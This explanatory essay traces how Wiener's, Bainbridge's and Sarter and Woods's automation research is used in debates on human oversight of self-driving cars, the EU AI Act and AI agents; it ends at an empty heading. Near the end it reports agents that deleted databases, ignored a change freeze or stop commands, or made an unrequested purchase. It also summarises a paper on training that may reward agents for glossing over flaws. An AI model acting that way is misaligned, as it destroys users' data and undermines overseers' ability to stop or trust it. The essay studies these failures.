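# How Earl Wiener's automation research is cited in debates on human oversight of AI

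## What Wiener, Bainbridge, Sarter and Woods found

Earl Wiener was an American researcher in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. He was a professor of management science at the University of Miami, and for more than two decades NASA funded his research on how airline crews worked with cockpit computers. He did much of it from the jump seat, the observer's seat in the cockpit, according to *Wiener's Laws* (2013), a tribute Aviation Week published a few weeks after he died that June at age 80.

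People now cite Wiener's findings outside aviation, in debates about self-driving cars, laws that require human oversight of automated decisions, and the supervision of AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out many steps of a task by themselves. Human oversight means monitoring an automated system with the ability to understand, stop or override it. "Human in the loop" covers arrangements in which a person must approve, correct or be ready to take over what a machine does. People in these debates usually also cite Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, and Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots at Ohio State University. Opposing sides cite the same few papers, so it helps to know which parts of them are measurements, which are pilots' opinions and which are informed guesses.

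### Whether to automate

By the late 1970s, cheap microprocessors had made it feasible to automate much of what pilots did by hand. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Wiener and Renwick Curry, of NASA's Ames Research Center, argued that the question had therefore changed from whether engineers could automate a task to whether they should. They doubted that handing a task to a machine always made the whole system safer, and they saw "some reason to believe" that cockpits had already gone past the best level of automation. They based this on accident and incident reports, simulator studies and their own interviews with crews and airline managers, not on an experiment of their own, and much of the paper is a list of questions for others to answer.

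Wiener and Curry also distinguished between automating control and automating monitoring. An autopilot automates control and leaves the pilot to monitor the computer, while an alarm automates monitoring, so that the computer monitors the pilot. A designer can automate a lot of either without automating much of the other. Their diagram shows too little automation leading to high workload and fatigue, and too much leading to boredom, complacency and an erosion of competence. They did not think that more alarms were always better. The Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and cautions and the 747 had 455, and many people in the industry felt that pilots could take in no more.

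Two of their cases went wrong in different ways. In the first, on a clear night in December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 were preparing to land at Miami when a landing-gear light failed to come on. Air traffic control sent the aircraft west at 2,000 feet while the crew looked into it, with the autopilot flying. The captain and first officer took the bulb fitting out and had trouble putting it back together. The autopilot disengaged without anyone noticing, and the aircraft began a slow spiral downward. An altitude alert chimed, and a radar operator in Miami who could see the descent on his screen asked the crew an ambiguous question. The crew had a full set of working instruments but never detected the descent, and the aircraft hit the ground.

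Wiener and Curry observed that in the Swift Aire accident of March 1979, a device meant to prevent a human error set off a chain of events that included that error. The device was an autofeather, which senses a loss of engine power and turns the propeller blades edge-on to the air so that a hurried crew doesn't shut down the wrong engine. The airline's Nord 262, a twin-engine propeller aircraft, had just left Los Angeles when the autofeather operated on the right engine. That engine had lost no power, but a hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism had broken. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was working, and people died when the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

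Researchers have named two ways of relying too much on a machine. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system because it usually works; Bhana (2010), in *By the Book*, treated it as interchangeable with overconfidence in automation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Neither label is easy to apply after a crash. Wiener and Curry described a Texas International crew whose stall warning went off falsely just before liftoff from Denver. Airspeed and pitch read normal, but the crew believed the warning, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. This looks like automation bias, but the pilots had a split second to decide, and Wiener and Curry thought they probably had little choice but to treat the warning as real.

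Even so, the two men did not oppose automation. They credited the ground proximity warning system with a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain after Congress required it in 1974, and they thought well of it on balance even though pilots complained about its false alarms. They wrote that it would be "unrealistic" to call for a halt to cockpit automation until researchers fully understood its effects. Instead, they asked designers to be careful and offered fifteen guidelines.

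Their 1980 remark about reliability is easy to overstate. It was a conjecture in a list of research questions, introduced by the words "it seems plausible", and later experimenters tested it. They reasoned that people cope well with very unreliable equipment because they expect it to fail, and that very reliable equipment seldom needs them to step in. Equipment of middling reliability might be "quite insidious", because it works often enough to seem dependable and then fails when its user isn't ready. In *Cockpit Automation*, Wiener (1985) was concerned with very high reliability instead, and questioned whether pilots could effectively monitor cockpit equipment that was so dependable. Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the other.

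### What automation leaves for people

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from cockpits. She used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one people expected. Designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, but the more advanced the system is, the more it may depend on what the operator does.

Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, an arbitrary collection that perhaps nobody has thought much about. The operator's job is then mostly to watch that the machine is working and take over when it isn't.

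Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and physical skill decays without use. Bainbridge cited studies of plant operators making a step change in a process. Experienced operators did it smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent a long time watching an automated process may have become inexperienced again. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average at that point. Wiener and Curry had some anecdotal support from aviation for this loss of skill. They quoted a flight training manager who had seen good first officers turn passive after only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. The manager's airline had doubled these officers' en-route training time for command of an older jet. But Wiener and Curry also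 noted that nobody had yet cited lost flying skill as a factor in any specific accident.

Bainbridge argued that operators also lose their knowledge of the process. Someone running a process by hand has a mental picture of what it has been doing and what it is about to do, and this picture takes time to build. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get the feel of the process. An operator who has to act fast when an automated plant fails does not have that time. The people then monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which their successors would not have.

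Bainbridge found similar problems with monitoring. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. So an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The deeper problem is that the plant's owners installed the computer because it does the job better than a person, and now they ask a person to check it. The operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgment was inadequate for the task to begin with, it is unclear why the operator's verdict should prevail. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge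 concluded. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training, because ordinary work no longer supplies the practice.

Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own, and the steps of her argument have different kinds of support. The half-hour limit comes from research on simple perceptual tasks such as detecting a light. Wiener and Curry had already pointed out that monitoring most real systems takes far more thought, so researchers would have to study complex systems separately. The "impossible task" argument rests on reasoning, not data. It applies most strongly where the person is supposed to verify each decision, and much less where the person only has to catch gross failures.

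Much of Bainbridge's paper proposes remedies, and she did not conclude that people should stop monitoring machines. The remedies include simulator practice, a period of hands-on control in each shift, automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and computers that make decisions by methods an operator can follow. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because autopilots of the period often failed in ways that were hard to notice. Wiener and Curry described a Pan American 707, cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic, whose autopilot disengaged so gently that the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.

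### Work at the wrong moment

In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reported a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who were flying the Boeing 757, which had a "glass cockpit", with computer screens where older aircraft had dials. Volunteer pilots gave their views in 1986 and again in 1987, and compared the 757 with aircraft they had flown before. They were generally enthusiastic about flying it but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Wiener summarized the findings in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, writing that the equipment worked "as advertised", that workload might go up or down, and that crews had less time near airports to look up from their instruments and keyboards.

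In the study's best-known figures, about 55 percent of pilots with more than a year on the 757 agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20 percent agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods (1993) reported these figures from Wiener's data in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed crews of the same aircraft type at another airline about a decade later and found "remarkable stability" in the answers, though pilots grew more comfortable with automation as they gained experience of it. These answers are pilots' opinions and don't show that 757 crews flew worse than crews in older aircraft.

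Wiener called one part of the complaint "clumsy automation", meaning automation that lightens work when there is little of it and adds work when people are busiest. A late runway change is a standard example. The crew of a modern airliner types the route, altitudes and speeds into a flight management system, a computer that can then steer the aircraft along the planned path. If air traffic control switches them to a different runway, someone has to retype part of the plan during the descent. Bhana used a runway change as the example of a reprogramming event in a survey of US airline pilots. The minutes of work in this table are invented to show the pattern.

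| Phase of flight | Minutes of work, flying by hand | Minutes of work, with the flight computer |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 60 minutes | 20 | 5 |
| Descent, 20 minutes, with a late runway change | 15 | 18 |
| Both phases | 35 | 23 |

On these numbers, the computer saves the pilots twelve minutes of work, all of it in the cruise, where they already had forty minutes to spare. In the descent, their slack shrinks from five minutes to two. Researchers who looked only at the total would judge the computer a success.

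Pilots can avoid some of this by not reprogramming. The 737-300 that Sarter and Woods studied has a simpler panel of knobs for dialing in a heading or altitude directly, and pilots said they "escape" to it when the keyboard becomes too much. How clumsy the automation is depends partly on who is using it. When Sarter and Woods asked pilots in a simulator to join a new course at low altitude, 93 percent of those with experience of the aircraft chose the panel, while five of the six who were just finishing their training chose the keyboard. At high altitude, with time to spare, most of the experienced pilots preferred the keyboard for an unplanned descent.

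### Automation surprises

To understand the reasons for Wiener's 55 percent, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asking them to describe surprises they had actually experienced. About 15 percent, or 135 pilots, replied. Their ratings broadly matched those Wiener had collected. Their descriptions included 54 reports of trouble entering data, 38 about the logic of the automatic vertical path and 28 about mode changes that nobody had commanded.

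One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control levelled them off at 29,000, and they did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before they worked out why. Once they started the descent themselves, the computer used a rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. This is an automation surprise, in which a machine does something its operator did not expect because the operator misunderstood what it was set to do.

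A related term, mode error, means an action that would be right in one setting of a machine but is wrong in its current one. A pilot makes one by typing a new altitude into the flight computer while the aircraft is still following the knobs on the panel. The 737-300 can also change mode by itself, for instance when it reaches a target altitude or its speed strays too far, so the pilot has to keep track of changes that nobody in the cockpit made.

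Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots, 14 of them experienced on the aircraft, fly an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The pilots handled routine tasks well, with fewer than six having difficulty with any of them, but they handled unusual situations badly. Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked how the pilot would abort at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Sixteen of the 20 did not mention disconnecting it, though the throttles would otherwise advance again after the pilot had pulled them back. Three of the sixteen recognized the omission when the experimenters asked about it directly. One of the four who answered correctly at once did not know why the step mattered. Later in the flight, the experimenters cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and some pilots took several minutes to notice that the indications had vanished from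 a display they were looking at.

Sarter and Woods built the scenario from problems their earlier work had turned up so that every pilot would run into them, so these numbers don't measure how often pilots get into trouble on ordinary flights. Nobody flew an older cockpit for comparison, and the takeoff result is based on what pilots said they would do. The study does establish that pilots who work a system well day to day may have serious gaps in their understanding of it without knowing it. Several said afterward that they had never thought about the situation before.

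Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew this research together into a short theory. They argued that automation surprises are most likely when the machine acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the user's mental model of how it works has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews generally discovered the problem from the aircraft's behavior, sometimes too late to recover. Woods and Sarter attributed such accidents to a breakdown in coordination between crew and machine, rejecting the usual explanations of human error and too much automation. In their account, few surprises end in a crash because skilled crews catch most of them, and a crash also requires other problems to coincide, such as fatigue, poor teamwork or unusual flight conditions.

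### Wiener's Laws

Wiener's Laws, a joke list, is the most quotable version of Wiener's thinking. Aviation Week published it in 2013 from a copy that Asaf Degani, Wiener's former student and co-worker, had sent in. The list has fifteen laws, numbered 17 to 31, with a note that the first sixteen are "intentionally left blank". Degani told the magazine, "Some are funny and some are dead serious," but did not identify the serious ones.

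Law 19, which now appears in arguments about self-driving cars, is a warning about automation: "Digital devices tune out small errors while creating opportunities for large errors." Law 21 is a criticism of the habit of blaming people for failures of the whole system: "In aviation, there is no problem so great or so complex that it cannot ..." Law 28 reads: "Any pilot who can be replaced by a computer should be." Read literally, it favors automation, or at least expresses no sympathy for a pilot who adds nothing to the machine. The laws are aphorisms with no data attached, and someone who wants to cite Wiener for or against keeping a person at the controls can find one that fits.

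Law 19 does at least have a serious counterpart. In *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, Wiener (1993) suggested that computer-controlled flight "may invite large blunders" while removing the small errors of manual flying. He called this a hypothesis, and the test he cited did not support it. With Curry and four other colleagues, he had compared crews in simulated flights on two aircraft of the same family, the DC-9-30 with a traditional cockpit and the MD-88 with a glass one. They found no statistically significant difference in the severity of the crews' errors, and two independent analyses agreed, though one simulator comparison can't settle the question for every aircraft.

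## The view that a person watching a reliable machine is a poor safeguard

Two journalists brought Law 19, on small and large errors, to the general public, and both linked it to the crash of Air France 447. William Langewiesche, a former pilot, introduced Vanity Fair readers to Wiener and a selection of the Laws in *The Human Factor* (2014). Tim Harford, an economist and columnist, discussed the crash and Law 19 in the Guardian in *Crash* (2016), then turned to self-driving cars.

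### From the cockpit to the car

99% Invisible's podcast episode *Children of the Magenta (Automation Paradox, pt. 1)* recounts the crash of Air France 447, which left Rio de Janeiro on the evening of May 31, 2009, with 228 people on board. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked a pressure probe, and the computers could no longer measure the Airbus's speed. The autopilot disengaged, and the flight controls dropped into a mode without their usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the nose is too high. One of the co-pilots pulled back on the stick. The stall warning sounded repeatedly, but the crew did not recover, and the aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the trouble began, killing everyone on board.

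Langewiesche, interviewed for the episode, blamed lost practice. The captain had logged 346 hours in the previous six months but had controlled an aircraft himself for only about four of them. 99% Invisible also suggested that the design of the controls had confused the crew about which mode they were in. An airline pilot who commented on the episode rejected the lost-practice explanation, arguing that years of ordinary hand-flying wouldn't have taught anyone to recover from a stall at high altitude. One crash can't settle which explanation is right, and the two call for different remedies. Both have precedents in the research, lost practice in Bainbridge's argument about skill and mode confusion in Sarter and Woods's work on modes.

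Harford read law 19 as a general rule that automation tidies up ordinary messes but occasionally makes an extraordinary one. Applied to cars, the argument has two steps. First, a car that drives itself most of the time must know its own limits and recognize that it is approaching them in time to hand over. Second, a driver who has not been following the road and has had little recent practice must take over in exactly the conditions the computer could not handle. The second step is Bainbridge's argument about control rooms applied to driving. Law 19 is only about the size of errors, not attention or practice, so it gives Harford a memorable phrase more than evidence.

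Harford suggested swapping the roles, so that the person does the work and the computer watches for mistakes. In Wiener and Curry's terms, this means automating the monitoring rather than the control. Ladkin (2016), in *Tim Harford on Automation and Safety*, pointed a mailing list on system safety to Harford's article on the day it appeared.

### What crash investigators found

Seventeen months later, a crash in Tempe, Arizona, closely followed Harford's outline. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

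The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path. At 1.2 seconds it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking at that point, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take over. They had also programmed it not to use emergency braking just to soften a crash it could no longer prevent. That left the operator to intervene, but she had completed the same trip 73 times without trouble and was streaming a video on her phone. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up about one second before impact.

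The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. It also reasoned that the better a system is, the more likely its operator is to miss a failure. This reasoning resembles Wiener's 1985 worry about very dependable equipment rather than the 1980 conjecture about moderately reliable equipment.

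But the investigators found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. Uber had made that harder. Five months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the video. It had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking because of possible radar interference. When a British research center restaged the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed down significantly. Harford preferred to have a computer monitor the road, and that arrangement might well have saved the woman, although having a person monitor the computer did not.

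Even so, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green found this inexplicable. He argued that if loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many uneventful trips, then "automation complacency" only moves the fault into the operator's head. The objection has merit, although the NTSB's rules bar it from assigning blame, and most of its findings about what went wrong concern the company.

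Investigators had already seen the pattern in a car sold to the public. Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods on a road for which Tesla had not intended the system. The NTSB reached nearly the same conclusion about a later crash in Delray Beach, Florida, where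 a Tesla also went under a truck.

Neither the Williston nor the Tempe report lists Wiener, Bainbridge, Sarter or Woods in its references. For the claim that people monitor automation badly, both reports rely mainly on Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues, who studied complacency in the laboratory. Christopher Hart, a member of the board, came closest to Wiener in a statement attached to the Williston report. He wrote that aviation had learned from experience that automating "because we can" does not necessarily make people and machines work better together. Wiener and Curry had made much the same point in 1980, but Hart did not name them. The crash reports therefore support Wiener's ideas but are not evidence that he directly influenced the investigators.

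*Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), a report by the car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers a larger set of crashes. Investigators started with 956 and set aside about half because the data were insufficient, Autopilot was off, another vehicle was at fault, or the crash was otherwise unrelated, which left 467. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. At least 13 fatal crashes involved foreseeable misuse. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings.

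These counts show that the failure is common enough to matter. They are not crash rates, so they don't show whether people crash more with Autopilot than without it. Crash files also leave out every time a driver noticed a problem and took over.

### The Miami verdict

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami became the first to decide a case about a fatal Autopilot crash. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

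The pre-trial record, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), contains evidence for both sides. McGee accepted that watching the road was his job. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45-mile-per-hour limit on that road. One of the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have crashed the same way in a car without Autopilot. But the car had detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and a pedestrian, and neither sounded an alert nor braked. In three months of ownership, McGee had also incurred 23 "strikeouts", Tesla's penalty for inattentive driving. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded all of this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

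The jury put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. Tesla's share came to about $43 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs mainly argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and did not adequately check their attention, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit as pending. In July the Chamber asked that court to vacate the verdict, as did Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

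The verdict shows that jurors may hold a manufacturer partly responsible for relying on a driver its own data showed to be unreliable, but it is not a finding about human attention. It may also apply to few other cases, because Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders. Marquette Law School noted that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and that in most states a driver found 67 percent responsible would collect nothing.

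### Remove the driver, or keep the system off the road

Some people who accept that a driver is a poor monitor conclude that carmakers should skip partial automation and build cars that never need a driver to take over. Others conclude that nobody should deploy a system whose safety depends on someone watching it.

In 2013 Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on highways and told them to keep watching the road. Cameras recorded some of them napping, putting on makeup or using their phones. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, which grew out of the project, told reporters in 2017 that this behavior was why the company had given up on features that hand control back to the driver.

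Waymo's later record is the best evidence that removing the driver can be safe. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The researchers worked for Waymo, and the data stop in January 2025. Because the study compared Waymo's cars with people driving ordinary cars, it doesn't show how the same software would have done with a supervisor at the wheel, so it can't establish that supervision was the weak part.

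Skipping the supervised stage is also difficult. Waymo tested its cars on public roads for years with trained people at the wheel before removing them, and the Uber car in Tempe was at that stage of development. A company that wants to do without human supervisors still needs them at first, when its software is least trustworthy. Tesla is attempting the same transition. It sells cars that drivers must supervise while expanding a robotaxi business from which it eventually means to remove drivers.

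People who agree about almost everything else disagree about which of the two conclusions applies to airliners. Langewiesche told 99% Invisible that aviation was heading for pilotless aircraft, and that by then people would only be in the way. Hart did not expect airliners without pilots any time soon, because nobody had found a "graceful exit" for when the automation fails or meets something its designers never imagined. His examples included the airliner that lost both engines to birds over New York in 2009. Hart leaned toward the second conclusion for cars, writing that if there is no such exit when something goes wrong, one should ask "whether the entire scenario should be avoided". The NTSB as a whole asked for less, recommending that manufacturers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to tell whether the driver is paying attention.

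Wiener's doubts about monitoring support the premise both camps share, that a person watching a reliable machine is a poor safeguard. But his work does not clearly support either camp's conclusion, because he and Curry did not call for a halt to automation, and they wrote their guidelines for cockpits with pilots.

### Human oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names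 explicitly. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act as adopted scheduled these duties to begin on August 2, 2026, for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

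The evidence from cars applies only partly to such decisions. A driver may have to watch an empty road and then react within a second, whereas a recruiter is reading a ranked list of applicants and has more time. The recruiter's difficulty is closer to the "impossible task" that Bainbridge described in process plants.

The best-known case against rules requiring human oversight is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies and makes two objections. The first is that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. The second is that the policies, by relying on that oversight, lend legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can adopt an algorithm with known problems, point to the official who reviews its output, and leave the problems unfixed. When something goes wrong, the official can be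 blamed. Experiments can test the first objection, but the second depends partly on what governments would have done without the rule, and some might have used the same algorithm with no review.

Madeleine Elish had already named this shifting of blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is built to crush in a collision to protect the people inside. The operator protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame, even though they may have had little control over what happened. Air France 447 was one of her main cases. Wiener made the same complaint as a joke in his law 21, that any problem in aviation can be blamed on the pilot, but Elish also explains who benefits. The aftermath in Tempe fits her description well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the death,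 and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. The Miami verdict fits only in part, since the jury gave the driver most of the responsibility but ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

The best defense of a legal duty starts with the fact that Article 14 binds the supplier, not the person at the screen, and requires that people can oversee the system effectively. On a strict reading, a supplier whose system nobody can oversee has broken the law, however diligent the overseer was. Article 14 would then, like the second conclusion about cars, bar systems that depend on a watcher who cannot do the job. A duty also guarantees that somebody has the authority to reverse a decision, which matters to an applicant whom a computer has wrongly rejected, even if reviewers miss many errors that nobody complains about. Ben Green's own proposal is similar. He would require agencies to show, before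 they adopt an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and would then put that justification to public review.

Whether the strict reading prevails depends on how regulators and courts interpret "effectively", and the Act's passage on automation bias offers it little support. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, noted that the Act requires suppliers to enable awareness of the bias, not to prevent it. They doubted that a duty of awareness would be easy to enforce, and argued that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects causes in the overseer's working conditions, which the supplier may never see. They proposed that the technical standards under the Act should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that suppliers would have to take account of the evidence and could not satisfy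 the law merely with warnings in a manual, like the several pages that came with McGee's Tesla.

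## The view that oversight can work if systems are designed for the overseer

Wiener and Curry treated poor monitoring as something that could be improved. Several of their 1980 guidelines recommend ways to do this, including making systems easy for operators to interpret, keeping peaks of work low, and training operators to monitor. Woods and Sarter later offered a theory consistent with this view, attributing automation surprises to poor coordination between crew and machine. If they are right, a missed failure partly reflects what the system displayed, when it alerted the operator, and how much other work it left them to do, all of which a designer can change.

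On this view, no one has to watch a display for hours while nothing happens. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, some pilots were slow to notice that the runway signal had been lost. More training might have helped them, but so might a screen that flagged the loss instead of going blank.

In 2023 the Microsoft researchers Sellen and Horvitz applied the argument to generative AI in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*. They drew on four familiar warnings from aviation, about lapses of vigilance, difficult takeovers, fading skills and misplaced trust. They advised designers to keep the person involved in the work, to be open about what the AI does badly, and to consider having the AI monitor the person, as a spelling checker does. Their "co-pilot" assisted someone who still made the critical decisions, as most AI products did that year. A coding agent in 2026 may take dozens of steps between human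 decisions, so the advice to keep people involved is harder to follow.

### How overseeing an agent may wear down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) worked out how the argument applies to AI agents. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no experiment. They summed up its thesis as "oversight degrades the overseer".

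Proponents of this view start from the fact that an agent's user wants a piece of work done but must also check how the agent does it. The agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and files faster than anyone can read them, and every so often it stops to request permission. After many such requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a habit known as approval fatigue.

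Because the agent does most of the work, the person steps in less often and has fewer chances to look for evidence or question an answer. Skills fade, and beginners may never develop them. The person also loses what psychologists call situation awareness, which here means knowing what the agent has done, why, and what it will do next. A person can lose either one without the other, as when an expert returns from a week's holiday with their skill intact but has lost track of the project.

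People short of either fall back on shortcuts. Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu studied experienced developers overseeing coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues report that these developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Both shortcuts save time and are probably right on most days.

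In the last step, careless approvals affect the AI's training. Companies train models partly on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users object. Suppose an agent can describe the same flawed change in two ways, one that mentions a doubtful step and one that glosses over it. A careful reviewer rejects the change either way, but a tired reviewer rejects it only if the description mentions the doubtful step. If the developer counts approvals as successes, training then favors descriptions that gloss over problems, which make the next reviewer even less careful. This happens whenever approval stops being a good sign that someone has checked the work, even if nobody intends it.

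The argument about the loss of skill and awareness applies Bainbridge's point about control rooms to software. The effect on training is new, because the control systems she described did not learn from their operators' approvals.

The evidence for the steps is uneven. The developer study bears directly on careless approval, though Passi is an author of both papers. For lost skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research in other settings, including a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which does not show that they would miss an agent's mistakes. Some of the evidence that overseers find the work numbing comes from a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post. Nobody has measured the training loop, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". The loop also depends on how companies train their models. Where they replace human ratings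 with ratings from other AI systems, human reviewers have less influence on training, whether they are tired or careful.

### A coding agent during an outage

Wiener's idea of clumsy automation adds the issue of timing, which Mitchell and colleagues do not discuss. In a hypothetical example, an engineer who maintains the software for an online shop used to spend 20 hours on a normal week's changes. With a coding agent, she spends five hours giving instructions and skimming the results. On Tuesday, at step 14 of a 60-step job, the agent changes the format in which the database stores orders. She approves the job as a whole.

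On Friday evening, payments start to fail. The agent investigates, then stops and asks her to choose between going back to last week's version of the software and applying a repair it has just written. Going back, usually the safe option, is unsafe this time because last week's version can't read any order stored since Tuesday. If she had written the code herself, she would have known that and decided in ten minutes. Instead, she has to either guess or spend 50 minutes reconstructing what the agent did while customers can't pay.

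She is still more than 14 hours ahead for the week, but the agent saved her time on ordinary working days and lost her 40 minutes in the one hour when she had none to spare. She may have lost no skill, so practice alone would not have fixed this. A better design would have shown her a warning on Tuesday that step 14 made it unsafe to go back, or required the agent to change the format in a way the older version could read. Either would have moved the work from Friday to Tuesday, in line with Wiener and Curry's advice to keep peaks of work low.

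Real agents have often caused trouble by not stopping. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 695 publicly reported failures of AI systems, from chatbots to agents that act alone. In one, a coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds, too fast for even an alert reviewer to step in. In another, a director at Meta who works on AI alignment watched an agent begin deleting her email in bulk. She recognized the problem and sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, and by the time she reached her computer the agent had deleted more than 200 messages.

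These two cases strongly support the design view, because human inattention wasn't the weak point. A third case comes close to an automation surprise. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's database although he had ordered a freeze on all changes. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent may not follow. Removing the agent's permission to delete would have been a real barrier.

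They conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how someone set the agent up, not only on the model inside it. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. An agent with permission only to report would have returned a list. Their cases come from public databases built largely on press reports, so they can't show how common such failures are, and they rarely include failures that somebody caught in time.

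### Remedies

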